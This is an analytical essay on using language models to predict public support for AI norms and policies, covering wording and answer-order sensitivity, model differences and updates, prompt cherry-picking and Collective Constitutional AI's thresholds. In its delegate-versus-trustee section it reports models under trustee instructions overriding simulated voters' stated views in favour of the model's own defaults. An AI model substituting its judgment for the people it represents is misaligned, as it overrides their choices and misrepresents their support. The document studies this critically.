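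Some of the results may reflect answer position rather than question wording. On the questions about forbidding and not allowing, the raw Llama 2 models moved 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction from people. The measure subtracts the share of A answers in one version from the share of B answers in the other, so a model that mostly picked A for any question would also produce a large negative number. The researchers had no human answers to the altered questions and compared only the direction of each change with older studies, so a model could pass even if its change was ten times too large.

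Results from later models are mixed. Rupprecht and colleagues tested several of the same changes on models from 2024. When a four-point scale gained a middle option, all nine models' answers moved towards the middle, as people's tend to. The preference for the last answer also appears in people who hear the options read aloud, but people who read them, as they would on a consultation website, tend to favour the first ones. Removing the "don't know" option shifted a few small models' answers slightly towards the middle and had little effect on the larger models. The two Claude models, which are newer still, were clearly sensitive to answer order, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare that sensitivity with people's.

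On this evidence, an organizer can't assume that a change in wording will affect a model's answers the way it affects people's. The effects sometimes match, but the models' answers also shift with wording changes that don't affect people's.

### What the participant would see

The defence from human sensitivity also covers only some kinds of wording. Suppose an organizer changes some words, and let H be the resulting change in real support if people voted on both versions. Let M be the change in predicted support. The rewording adds an error of

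M − H.

When the new words are in the statement, people would see them too, so H may be well above or below zero. "Companies should not be allowed to train chatbots on private messages" and "Companies should be forbidden to train chatbots on private messages" would have the same legal effect, but people are usually more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. If real support differs by 8 points between the two, an accurate model should predict that difference. A model that predicted equal support would be wrong, even though its predictions were stable. Models may make mistakes here, because a research review by Chang and Bergen (2024), cited by Shor and colleagues, reports that language models often have difficulty with negation.

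Participants never see the rest of the prompt. Nobody's opinion on private messages depends on whether a program lists their age before their education, so H is exactly zero and all of M is error:

| Change | Would participants see it? | Correct change in predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the statement | Yes | The same as the change in real votes |
| Reversing the answers on the voting screen and in the prompt | Yes | The same as the change in real votes |
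| Reversing the answers in the prompt only | No | None |
| Putting the letters A and B beside the answers in the prompt | No | None |
| Changing the order of facts about the person | No | None |
| Turning a bulleted profile into a sentence | No | None |
| Asking about "this respondent" instead of "you" | No | None |

If two wordings that only the model sees give estimates of the same quantity that differ by M, at least one estimate is off by at least M/2. In the order experiment, the highest and lowest figures for the abortion item differed by 19.9 points and referred to the same 200 people. Whatever those people really thought, at least one of the hundred orders gave a figure that was off by about 10 points or more. This holds even if part of the spread was noise, because an organizer who ran the prompt once would have received that noise as part of the answer.

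Whether predictions should reflect an effect of answer order depends on how the platform shows the buttons. If they always appear as "agree, disagree, pass", their order may slightly affect participants' votes, and predictions of those votes should include that effect. Copying the button order into the prompt doesn't guarantee this, because the order may shift the model's answers towards the last option but people's towards the first. If the platform shuffles the buttons for each participant, the effect on votes largely averages out, and any position effect in the predictions is an error.

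Paraphrases need the most care, because they can seem to affect only the model. An organizer might tidy up a participant's clumsy statement in the prompt but leave it unchanged on the website. The model then predicts approval of a sentence that nobody will vote on. The tidier version may also mean something slightly different to the public, even if the organizer considers the two equivalent. Huber and Paris (2013) questioned this assumption in the classic American example, asking whether people think of the same programmes when they hear "welfare" as when they hear "assistance to the poor".

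## The instruction given to the model, and which model receives it

Changing the instruction can change the model's task, whereas changing the order of facts or the form of a question still leaves it predicting how the participant would answer. To predict how a tenant would vote on a rent cap, the model has to infer the tenant's opinion, but to say what would be best for the tenant, it has to judge what a rent cap does. Prompts for the two tasks can contain the same participant description, and a program can turn either output into a vote.

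### As the person would vote, or in the person's interest

In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters. In political theory, a delegate votes as the people they represent would vote, while a trustee does what they judge to be best for those people. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

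GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans, including their jobs, health, religion and party. Fulay and colleagues then chose 15 proposals and wrote a reversed version of each. For example, one statement says sex education should be mandatory in schools, and its counterpart says it should be optional or left to parents. Ten of the proposals are contested, such as increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, such as requiring vaccination for school. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku voted on behalf of the fictional people.

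The delegate prompts are five versions of one request, such as "How would this person vote on the given issue?" The model gives a reason and a yes or no. The trustee prompts don't ask for a vote at all. Three of them ask the model to score, from 0 to 100, how good the short-term and long-term results would be for the person if the proposal passed and if it failed. Another three ask for a score for each five-year period over the next 30 years. A program combines the scores into a vote. In the simpler version, with a weight α on the short term,

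U(yes) = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score.

The program calculates U(no) in the same way from the scores for failure, and votes yes if U(yes) is higher.

Margaret, one of the fictional voters, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. Under a trustee prompt, GPT-4o scored having the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and not having it at 50 and 40, so the vote is yes however the short and long term are weighted.

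Maria is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, a Claude model voted against universal healthcare. Its trustee scores were 55 and 70 if the proposal passed, and 75 and 50 if it failed. The vote is yes only when

55α + 70(1 − α) > 75α + 50(1 − α),

which means when α is below 0.5. The weight isn't in the prompt, and the model never sees it, but it decides Maria's vote.

### Where the trustee votes moved

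Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, without a biography. They call this answer the model's default. The table gives the share of votes on contested proposals that agreed with the default, with the trustee votes weighted towards the long term:

| Model | Delegate votes | Trustee votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
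| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

GPT-4o's agreement rose by 20 percentage points, so at least a fifth of its votes must have changed. The exact number can't be calculated from these shares, and it is higher if some votes moved the other way.

On some proposals, votes under the trustee prompts were close to unanimous. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% under the delegate prompts to 92% under the trustee prompts, and with Claude Haiku alone it rose from 46% to 92%. GPT-4o's support for universal healthcare rose from 65% to 100%. Most of the change came from Republican and poorer voters. Republicans' agreement with the model's default rose from 19% to 62%, while Democrats' agreement fell from 92% to 86%.

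Trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion on most of the proposals where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults almost always matched the experts on these proposals, so the change could reflect the models' knowledge or their own views.

Fulay and colleagues interpret the shift on contested proposals as bias towards the default, but the results on the reversed statements suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In averages of the published rates, Claude Sonnet moved towards its default on both versions, from 58% to 74% on the original statements and from 57% to 70% on the reversed ones. GPT-4o mini rose from 63% to 94% on the originals but fell from about 60% to 51% on the reversed ones. In its trustee votes, 97% supported a statement in favour of raising tariffs, and 100% supported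 the opposite statement, in favour of keeping them low. The model seems to score almost any proposal as better for the person if the proposal passes. Fulay and colleagues noticed the instability on tariffs and suspect that this model isn't capable enough to give reliable scores.

Even a capable model's votes as a trustee may reasonably differ from its default answer. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage when prompted for its own view, but its votes for the increase rose from 64% when prompted as a delegate to 72% when prompted as a trustee. The default prompt concerns whether a policy would benefit society as a whole, while the trustee prompts concern one person, who might gain from a higher wage even if the model rates the policy as bad overall.

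The experiment can't show how much of the shift comes from the instruction alone, because the trustee prompts also replace a yes or no with numerical scores. The voters are fictional, so there are no real votes to check the delegate predictions against.

### A choice about representation

GPT-4o predicts a different quantity under each instruction, so the shift in predicted support is not an error here, although a shift caused by the prompt alone normally is. The model could correctly predict both that Margaret would vote against the pension and that she would gain from it.

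The model is asked to predict approval only under the delegate instruction. Adding up trustee votes gives an estimate of how many people would benefit from a proposal, so an organizer who published that figure as public support would be misreporting it, even if every score were correct.

A serious argument for trustees is that people vote on proposals they have had little time to study, and some might prefer a representative that draws on the evidence about fluoride or vaccines. But participants have no say in what the model counts as a benefit, and in this experiment it overruled Republican voters far more often than Democratic ones. Fulay and colleagues also warn that widespread use of trustees could concentrate power in the companies providing the models. They argue that users should know if a system defers to a model's judgment in this way.

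An organizer might also ask for a trustee without meaning to. One of the five delegate prompts tells the model to act as the person's proxy and vote "on their behalf". A human proxy often has some discretion, so a model could take this as permission to use its own judgment. The published rates average over all five prompts, so they don't show whether this one produced different votes. The same ambiguity can arise with an agent that writes opinions for an absent user, as on HABERMOLT. For example, a 17-year-old user might oppose a daily limit on how long teenagers can talk to a chatbot, but an agent trying to serve the user's interests might support it.

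### The same prompts on different models

Changing only the model also shifted the delegate votes by up to 20 percentage points. Across the same 100 biographies and five prompts, average support for more immigration was 46% with Claude Haiku, 59% with Claude Sonnet, 64% with GPT-4o mini and 66% with GPT-4o.

Shor and colleagues used only GPT-3.5 Turbo in their order-shuffling experiment, but they tested 31 models against real survey answers, comparing predicted with actual support for each of the 30 policies. The average error ranged from 8.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24.1 for Tulu 3 8B, a small open model.

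They also give each model a "Majority" score, ranging from 0.633 to 0.933. The draft doesn't define this score, but every value is a multiple of 1/30, so it is almost certainly the share of policies for which the model correctly predicted which side the majority took. If so, the models got between 19 and 28 of the 30 policies right.

The best model depends on the measure:

| Model | Individual answers correct | Average error in support | Majorities right | Error in ideological position |
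|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 10.2 points | 25 of 30 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6% | 8.2 points | 25 of 30 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.5% | 14.0 points | 27 of 30 | 0.60 |
| Granite 4 Small | 69.2% | 13.3 points | 28 of 30 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 15.4 points | 23 of 30 | 0.53 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 65.1% | 24.1 points | 20 of 30 | 0.62 |

For the last column, Shor and colleagues placed each respondent on a single ideological scale using all of that person's answers. They did the same with the simulated answers and averaged the squared distance between the two positions. Claude 3 Haiku predicted individual answers best but ranked 26th of 27 models on ideology. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on ideology, although its error in support was nearly twice that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

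Granite 4 Small got the most majorities right despite an unremarkable average error, because a prediction gets the majority wrong only if it falls on the wrong side of 50%. Predicting 95% support for a policy with 65% is off by 30 points but gets the majority right, while predicting 48% for a policy with 52% is off by only 4 points but gets it wrong.

Averages can also hide very large errors on individual policies. Mistral Small 24B's predictions were within about 7 points of the survey on half of the policies, but one was off by 70 points. An organizer who chose the model for its typical accuracy could then use it on a statement where its error is that large.

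### When the best prompt depends on the model

A Chilean benchmark suggests that the best prompt can depend on the model, so an organizer may not be able to settle the wording before choosing the model. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) used a national survey of 1,482 people from August and September 2024. One prompt listed demographic facts such as region, age, education and occupation. The other added the person's interest in politics and ideological identification. The researchers ran both prompts with four models on 16 questions, for 128 combinations.

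Before that, they had tried both prompts on 13 models with a single question, about the state of the country's economy. Adding the political facts helped some models and hurt others:

| Model | Correct with demographics only | Correct with political facts added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.1% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 43.9% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 47.6% |

o3-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o mini when given only demographics, but almost 8 points less accurate with the longer prompt. With 1,482 respondents, chance is unlikely to explain a reversal of that size. The models are old, and this is only one question, but an organizer who tests prompts on a cheap model and then switches to a better one could see a similar reversal.

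In the main benchmark, accuracy depended heavily on the question. González-Bustamante and colleagues report high accuracy on trust in institutions, including 94% for three models on trust in political parties. But the 94% could come from giving every respondent the same answer.

The published figures suggest that the models gave everyone the most common answer. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given answer that are correct, averaged across the answers and weighted by how common each one is. If a model gives everyone the most common answer, and a share p of people gave that answer, accuracy is p and precision is p × p. For p = 0.94, precision is about 0.88. All three models had an accuracy of 0.940 and a precision of 0.883. The two GPT models fit the same pattern on trust in Congress, with an accuracy of 0.893 and a precision of 0.797. An organizer can't use a question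 with such a one-sided result to tell which model is better at distinguishing between people.

### Updates to a model

An organizer can also end up with a different model without choosing one, because companies update the models they offer. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) raised serious early concerns about whether anyone could reproduce synthetic survey results. According to Shor and colleagues, the paper found that models reproduced overall public opinion accurately, but that results could change significantly as the models were updated.

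The models from that period are out of date, so we can infer little about today's models from the size of those changes. But the same thing can still happen when a service offers a model name that points to whichever version is current. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found one such name, "jev-latest", which pointed to version 1.13 when they checked. If the provider moves such a name to a new version halfway through a consultation, early and late participants get predictions from different models.

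### Whether newer and larger models are steadier

A new version of the model might be worth the disruption if it were more accurate or less sensitive to wording. These are separate advantages, because a model can make the same wrong prediction however the prompt is worded. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about accuracy.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 47 models answer a 68-question Lithuanian workplace survey as 100 real employees, using facts such as age, education and position. They combined five comparisons with the human answers into a score from 0 to 1. They compared successive releases in ten product lines. The newest release scored below an earlier one by more than chance would explain in five of the lines, and it did not score clearly higher in any. GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest of the 47 models, at 0.51, and the older MiniMax M3 scored highest, at 0.81.

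That gap exaggerates the difference for an organizer who only wants to predict support. More than half of it comes from one test of whether attitudes to change affect work performance through engagement, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that this part of the score was very noisy. The comparison between distributions of answers is the closest to predicting support. The new models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each scored 0.69 on it, below MiniMax M3 at 0.71 and the median of 0.75 for all 47 models, so they had no advantage on this measure either. They ran with as little reasoning as their providers allowed, which may have held them back, and questions about work may not be a good guide to questions about policy.

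The survey also showed that results can depend on how an organizer connects to a model. GPT-6 Luna is available as an ordinary text generator and as a "decision model", which returns a probability for each point on a rating scale. Both versions tended to give higher agreement ratings than the employees did, regardless of topic. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations of the human answers for the text generator and 1.48 for the decision model. This tendency would inflate predicted support for almost any proposal. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė couldn't confirm that both services ran the same underlying model, and the prompts also differed, so the interface may not be the only cause.

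On policy questions, newer models still disagree widely. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each model was given the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 real respondents, chosen so that their opinions matched those of the poll's panel. Among panel members who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction. The six models predicted 29%, 43%, 47%, 51%, 70% (GPT-6 Luna) and 89% (Qwen 3.8 Flash).

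When Jang and colleagues added short summaries of both sides' arguments to the prompt, support for resuming fell in five of the six models, by 28 points in Qwen 3.8 Flash, and rose in the sixth. In the real panel, it rose by about 2 points after people saw presentations and study materials. The organizer's choice of model can therefore determine both the starting figure and whether extra text raises or lowers it.

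In a separate test with eight survey questions, Jang and colleagues varied the persona given to GPT-6 Sol. When the persona contained four demographic facts, 76% of the simulated Koreans preferred renewable energy to recycling as the priority for climate technology. When it also contained a written profile, only 12% did. The real figure was 51%. The average error across all eight questions barely reflected this shift, at 30 points with the demographic facts alone and 31 with the profile added.

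These results don't support waiting for a newer model to solve the problem. The draft by Shor and colleagues gives a mixed picture too. Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly larger average error than Gemini 2.0 Flash, 9.0 points against 8.2, but got one more majority right. GPT-5 mini had a larger error than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14.0 points against 10.2, but got 27 majorities right instead of 24. (It is a small version of its generation, so this isn't a clean test of progress.)

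Larger models tend to be somewhat more accurate. In the same draft, commercial cloud models predicted 70.7% of individual answers correctly on average, compared with 66.5% for open models with roughly 8 billion parameters. There is less evidence that larger models are steadier. In the answer-order test by Chen and colleagues, the larger Claude model was only slightly steadier than the smaller one.

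That comparison doesn't cover the newest models. The Lithuanian survey included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, but with one prompt and no policy questions. Both new Google models in that survey were from the Flash line, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė left out Mistral Large 4 because it was available only through an intermediary. Jang and colleagues tried several question formats with GPT-6 Sol, and its average error stayed between 29 and 33 points. But as the climate question shows, individual results can change a lot while the average stays stable. To find out whether any of these models is steadier, researchers would need to give it several wordings of the same approval question and count how many predictions change.

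## When a change of wording changes which AI norms have majority support

An organizer who publishes a list of approved AI norms needs only a yes or no for each one, so most changes in the predictions don't affect the list. For example, a prediction can move from 6 to 7 without changing whether the participant counts as approving. A new wording is more likely to change the list when the model places many participants near the line between disapproval and approval, and when norms are close to the level of support they need.

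### From a shift in ratings to a shift in support

Suppose a new wording raises every prediction by *s* points. Everyone already at the cut-off ℓ still counts towards predicted support, and the people who were at most *s* points short now reach it:

new support = old support + share of participants with ℓ − s ≤ prediction < ℓ.

If the new wording lowers every prediction by *s*, support falls by the share of participants whose predictions were at least ℓ but less than ℓ + *s*.

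An invented example of a norm is "A chatbot should tell its user whenever it draws on an earlier conversation." A model predicts how 100 participants would rate this norm from 1 to 7, and the organizer counts a rating of 5 or more as approval.

| Predicted rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Predicted support for the norm, counted as ratings of 5 or higher, is 46%. If a new wording raises every rating by one point, the nine people at 4 move to 5, and support rises to 55%, a majority. Lowering every rating by one point would have a larger effect, because the 19 people at 5 would move to 4 and support would fall to 27%.

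The effect of a shift therefore depends on how many predictions are next to the cut-off, and simulated answers often crowd together there. In Pew Research Center's experiment, digital twins rated how well the phrase "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump. This table counts "fairly well" and "very well" as approval, then moves every answer up or down one step on the four-step scale:

| Approval | US adults | Twins |
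|---|---|---|
| As published | 38% | 53% |
| Every answer one step higher | 59% | 97% |
| Every answer one step lower | 16% | 5% |

The twins gave Trump a majority that he didn't have among real adults. Their result was also far more sensitive to a shift in answers, because 92% of them chose one of the two middle answers, on either side of the dividing line, compared with 43% of adults. A light rewording would rarely move every answer by a full step, but when a process uses averaged ratings, which can fall just short of a cut-off, smaller shifts also have a larger effect if answers crowd near it.

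Some AI norms would keep majority support even if a change of wording lowered every predicted answer by one step. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model of that name, includes a survey about the 11 articles of the Swiss AI Charter, a list of principles for chatbots. When asked how far chatbots should follow the article on an AI's identity and limits, 66.1% of respondents chose the strongest of five answers and 22.4% chose the next strongest. If a model predicted these answers perfectly and a new prompt then lowered each prediction by one step, predicted support, counting the top two answers, would fall from 88.5% to 66.1%.

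### Why more participants don't help

Organizers usually deal with uncertainty by recruiting more people. To see why that fails here, write each prediction as

prediction_i = true rating_i + b + e_i.

The term e_i is the error specific to participant *i*, and b is an error that the wording adds for everyone. Averaging over *n* participants shrinks the contribution of the individual errors in proportion to 1/√n if they are independent, but it doesn't reduce b.

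Sampling error shrinks in the same way as the individual errors. For the invented norm, the standard error with 100 randomly chosen participants is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. An organizer would have to call both 46% and 55% too close to decide. With 10,000 participants and the same distribution of ratings, the margin is about 1 point. One wording now shows a clear minority and the other a clear majority, and each result looks conclusive on its own.

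Pew Research Center's simulation produced false majorities even with thousands of twins. Of the twins, 88% answered that India had been getting stronger, compared with 30% of adults, and 77% answered that Canada had been getting weaker, compared with 23%. These results came from a single configuration, so they don't measure the effect of wording. But a large sample also wouldn't remove a wording effect that the twins shared.

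### What choosing among prompts adds

An organizer who tries several prompts can keep the one that gives the preferred result. Suppose predicted support for a norm varies across prompt variants with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, and that the variants are independent and normally distributed. A variant picked at random gives *m* on average. The highest of K variants gives, on average,

m + c_K × σ,

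where c_K depends only on the number of attempts:

| Variants tried (K) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_K | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Going from one variant to ten adds about 1.5σ, while the next 90 add only about 1σ more.

Suppose a norm's predicted approval averages 46% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A majority is then two standard deviations above the mean, and a single prompt has about a 2% chance of producing one. The chance that at least one prompt produces a majority is 21% with ten prompts and 90% with 100. If the norm averaged 40%, a majority would be five standard deviations above the mean, and even a million prompts would probably not produce one.

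Real prompts are unlikely to fit the assumptions exactly. A hundred paraphrases of one template resemble each other, so they give an organizer fewer chances of a favourable result than a hundred independent prompts would. An organizer who also varies the model and the participant description has a larger σ to exploit. The gain also applies to one norm at a time. If an organizer chooses a single prompt for all the norms because it favours a particular one, the results for unrelated norms are still largely a matter of luck.

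### Majorities that reordering reversed

The 100 shuffled prompts that Shor and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 Turbo allow a check of this arithmetic. Predicted support crossed 50% for only two of the 30 policies, joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) and cutting police spending. These are the five policies whose average was closest to 50%:

| Policy | Average support | Standard deviation | Distance from 50% | Order that came closest to reversal |
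|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the TPP | 52.1% | 2.8 | 0.8 standard deviations | 44.4% (reversed) |
| Cut police spending | 45.0% | 3.4 | 1.5 | 52.3% (reversed) |
| Ban assault rifles | 55.4% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 50.3% |
| Restore the health insurance mandate | 57.0% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 50.5% |
| Make concealed-carry permits easier | 40.0% | 1.7 | 5.9 | 44.7% |

Among 100 variants, the one that moves a prediction furthest toward 50% should land about 2.5 standard deviations from the average. Majority support changed for the two policies whose averages were within that distance of 50%, and nearly changed for the next two. The abortion item had the widest range, from 21% to 41%, but never reached a majority.

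An organizer who picked one order at random would seldom reverse a majority. If support is normally distributed across orders, about 23% of orders put the TPP below 50% and about 7% put cuts to police spending above it. A random order would therefore reverse about 0.3 of the 30 majorities on average. An organizer who tried ten orders would have a 92% chance of reversing the TPP result and about a 50% chance of reversing the one for police spending. Some of this variation may be noise between runs, especially for the TPP, but an organizer can select a favourable run as easily as a favourable order.

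Reordering the facts in the prompt thus reverses only close results, and which results are close depends on the cut-off. If a policy needed two-thirds support instead of a simple majority, ten of the 30 would pass under some orders and fail under others, compared with two under a simple majority. The ten include rules on carbon dioxide, expanding Medicare and legal status for immigrants. The same 100 prompts produce more reversals at two-thirds because average support for ten policies lay between 65% and 73%. A three-quarters requirement would bring the number back to two. A two-thirds rule would therefore make the list of approved policies much more dependent on the order of facts in the prompt, even though supermajority rules are usually meant to make decisions safer.

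### Whether personas, instructions and models reach further

Changing the model can reverse many more majorities. In the same draft, the best of 31 models, Granite 4 Small, predicted the right majority for 28 of the 30 policies, and the worst, Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, for 19. Their predicted majorities therefore differ on at least 9 policies and at most 13. GPT-5 mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo were closer in accuracy, with 27 and 24 right, but their predictions must still differ on at least three.

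Updating a model can also change its ratings substantially. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, gave identical prompts to three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released between June 2023 and January 2024. The prompts told the model to answer as a man, as a woman or from a neutral position, and to rate how much harm a claim could do to a particular group. When the model answered as a man, its average rating for claims about Black Americans changed by 2.05 points between the first and second versions. Its ratings as a woman for claims about abortion changed by only 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant.

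The one-point shift in the invented example is within the range that Neumann and colleagues found, although their models are very old and their task is closer to content moderation than to voting. Ratings also didn't always move in the same direction across personas. On claims about illegal immigration, ratings from the first to the last version rose by 0.39 points when the model answered as a man and fell by 1.05 when it answered as a woman. An update like that could leave total support nearly unchanged but reverse the result in one group.

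Changing the persona can also overturn results that no reordering would change, as in the simulated elections by Li and colleagues and the Korean question about climate technology. A trustee instruction can do the same if someone reports the resulting votes as approval.

These comparisons can't reliably rank the three kinds of change, because they involve different models and questions, and the persona and instruction results are among the largest in their studies. They do show that an organizer who fixes the order of facts, but not the model, the description or the task, has controlled only the smallest of these known sources of reversed majorities.

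### How Collective Constitutional AI chose its rules

The best-documented attempt to let the public write rules for a language model relied on human votes. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked with 1,002 US adults to produce a constitution, a list of written principles that a company uses to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

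The participants matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography. They used a modified version of Polis, which required them to vote on at least 30 statements, if that many were available, before adding their own. The team wrote 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

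The team then calculated a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the score for a statement *s* is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s),

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. The multiplication protects smaller groups, because a statement can't score well if either group rejects it. If 60% of each group agrees, the score is only 0.36. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

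Huang and colleagues had no natural cut-off, so they counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, found 95, and took the 95 highest-scoring public statements. This put the effective cut-off at 0.723. A statement that both groups support equally needs 85% agreement in each to reach it.

A principle needed much more than majority support to be adopted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose govern the model even when people who disagreed are using it. A norm adopted only because of a prompt's wording would likewise apply to everyone.

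Agreement with most of the statements was far from 50%. Huang and colleagues measured division as 1 minus the gap between the share agreeing and the share disagreeing. The median was 0.25, a gap of 75 points, as when 85% agree and 10% disagree. A modest change of wording couldn't reverse a majority that large, but it could still change which statements entered the constitution, because the cut-off was just above the median score. If agreement in both groups rose from 84% to 86%, a statement's score would rise from 0.706 to 0.740, and the statement would be included.

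The 95 places also worked as a quota, so a new prompt that lowered every statement's score by the same amount would leave the ranking and the constitution unchanged. With a fixed requirement such as 75% approval, the same shift could exclude many norms. Under a quota, the list changes only when the wording affects some statements more than others, for example if a model responds differently to "the AI should" and "the AI should not".

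The organizers influenced the wording even without predictions. They rewrote unclear submissions, merged similar statements and turned each result into an instruction for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these steps and the choice of cut-off gave them "researcher degrees of freedom". To limit their influence, they changed the wording as little as possible and had several people merge the statements independently.

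Changing a few principles near the cut-off might make little difference to the finished model. The public constitution shared only about half its ideas with Anthropic's, yet models trained on each did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. But the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The evaluations didn't measure how closely either model followed any particular principle, so we can't tell from them what adding or removing one would do.

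### Where predictions could replace votes

The 275 statements received an average of about 139 votes each, leaving about 86% of the possible votes missing. If an organizer had a language model fill them in, predictions would outnumber human votes by about six to one.

Suppose 85% of the people who voted on a statement agreed, equally in both groups, and the model's predictions for everyone else were 5 points too low. Combined agreement would be

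0.14 × 85% + 0.86 × 80% = 80.7%,

and the score would fall from 0.723 to 0.651. A statement on the threshold would drop below the old median. If the model were too low by the same amount on every statement, the ranking would barely change, so the damage comes from errors specific to certain statements.

Predictions for a group are often less accurate than predictions for the whole population. Pew Research Center found an average error of 12.4 points for all adults, 13.6 for Democrats and 16.1 for Republicans, including people who lean towards each party. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Shor and colleagues found a median error of 9 points for all respondents, 11 for Democrats and 29 for Republicans. The opinion groups on Polis aren't political parties, but similar errors could affect their predicted scores.

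An error in one group's predicted support is diluted in the total across all participants, but not in the group-aware score. Suppose group B contains a third of the participants, 85% of each group actually agrees with a norm, and the model underestimates group B's agreement by 15 points. Predicted total support falls by only 5 points, to 80%, but the score falls from 0.723 to 0.595. A rule designed to protect a minority can therefore exclude a norm because the model underestimated that minority's support for it.

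Models could also predict support for statements that nobody has voted on. When the organizers of Collective Constitutional AI merged two statements about honest and helpful answers into one, no participant had voted on the merged version. An organizer could use a model to estimate support for several merged versions immediately and keep the one with the highest estimate, which would be best-of-K selection applied to the norm itself. This is legitimate if the chosen version really is more popular, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, because selection favours versions whose support the model overestimates as well as versions that are popular.

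In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) chose principles for AI behavior without holding votes on individual principles. They collected people's written descriptions of how AI should behave and had GPT-4.1 split them into separate principles. Another model turned each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program grouped similar ones. GPT-4.1 then summarized the five most central principles in each group. Bell and colleagues chose among the summaries by how central each was among the embeddings, which they used as a "soft proxy for consensus".

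Centrality measures how typical a text is, so it doesn't predict approval. If many people write about a subject they disagree on, a principle about it could be central without being popular. GPT-4.1's wording of a summary also affects the summary's position among the embeddings, and so may affect whether it is included in the constitution. In a later comparison, people strongly preferred the finished constitution to one made by an earlier method. That vote supports the list as a whole, but it doesn't establish that each principle has majority support.

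### When the wording becomes decisive

Changing the prompt can change whether a norm is adopted only if support is close to the cut-off. How much influence this gives the person who writes the prompt also depends on how the process uses the support figure. Under a hard 50% cut-off, 49% and 51% lead to opposite decisions. Huang and colleagues considered an alternative that keeps every statement and uses its score to set how often it appears in training. A 2-point shift would then change a norm's weight only slightly.

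This influence is harder to challenge if the organizer publishes only the final percentages, because participants cannot find out that another reasonable prompt would have given 46% instead of 55%. The Collective Constitutional AI team published its anonymized votes and the code that turned them into a constitution, so outsiders can test another cut-off or scoring rule. To be equally open, a process based on predictions would also have to publish its prompts and the model version.

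The last condition is that no human vote follows. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) set objectives for how chatbots should respond to questions about mental health, using a process that had a hard cut-off but ended with a human vote. GPT-4 drafted the objectives from statements that about 300 members of the public had widely agreed with, and seven mental health experts revised them. About 300 people then voted. An objective was kept only if more than 75% of all voters and more than 66% of the least supportive group supported it.

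Konya and colleagues found that support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%, and at least 92% in every group they examined. These results are well above the cut-offs, and they come from people, so no prediction prompt could have produced them.

A later vote can't restore a norm that predictions kept off the ballot, although voters can reject one that the model wrongly predicted would be popular. An organizer who wanted to block a norm would need to influence only the first stage, when candidates are chosen, and the final vote would still show high support for everything on the list. Organizers also have the most reason to use predictions at that stage, because it has the most statements.

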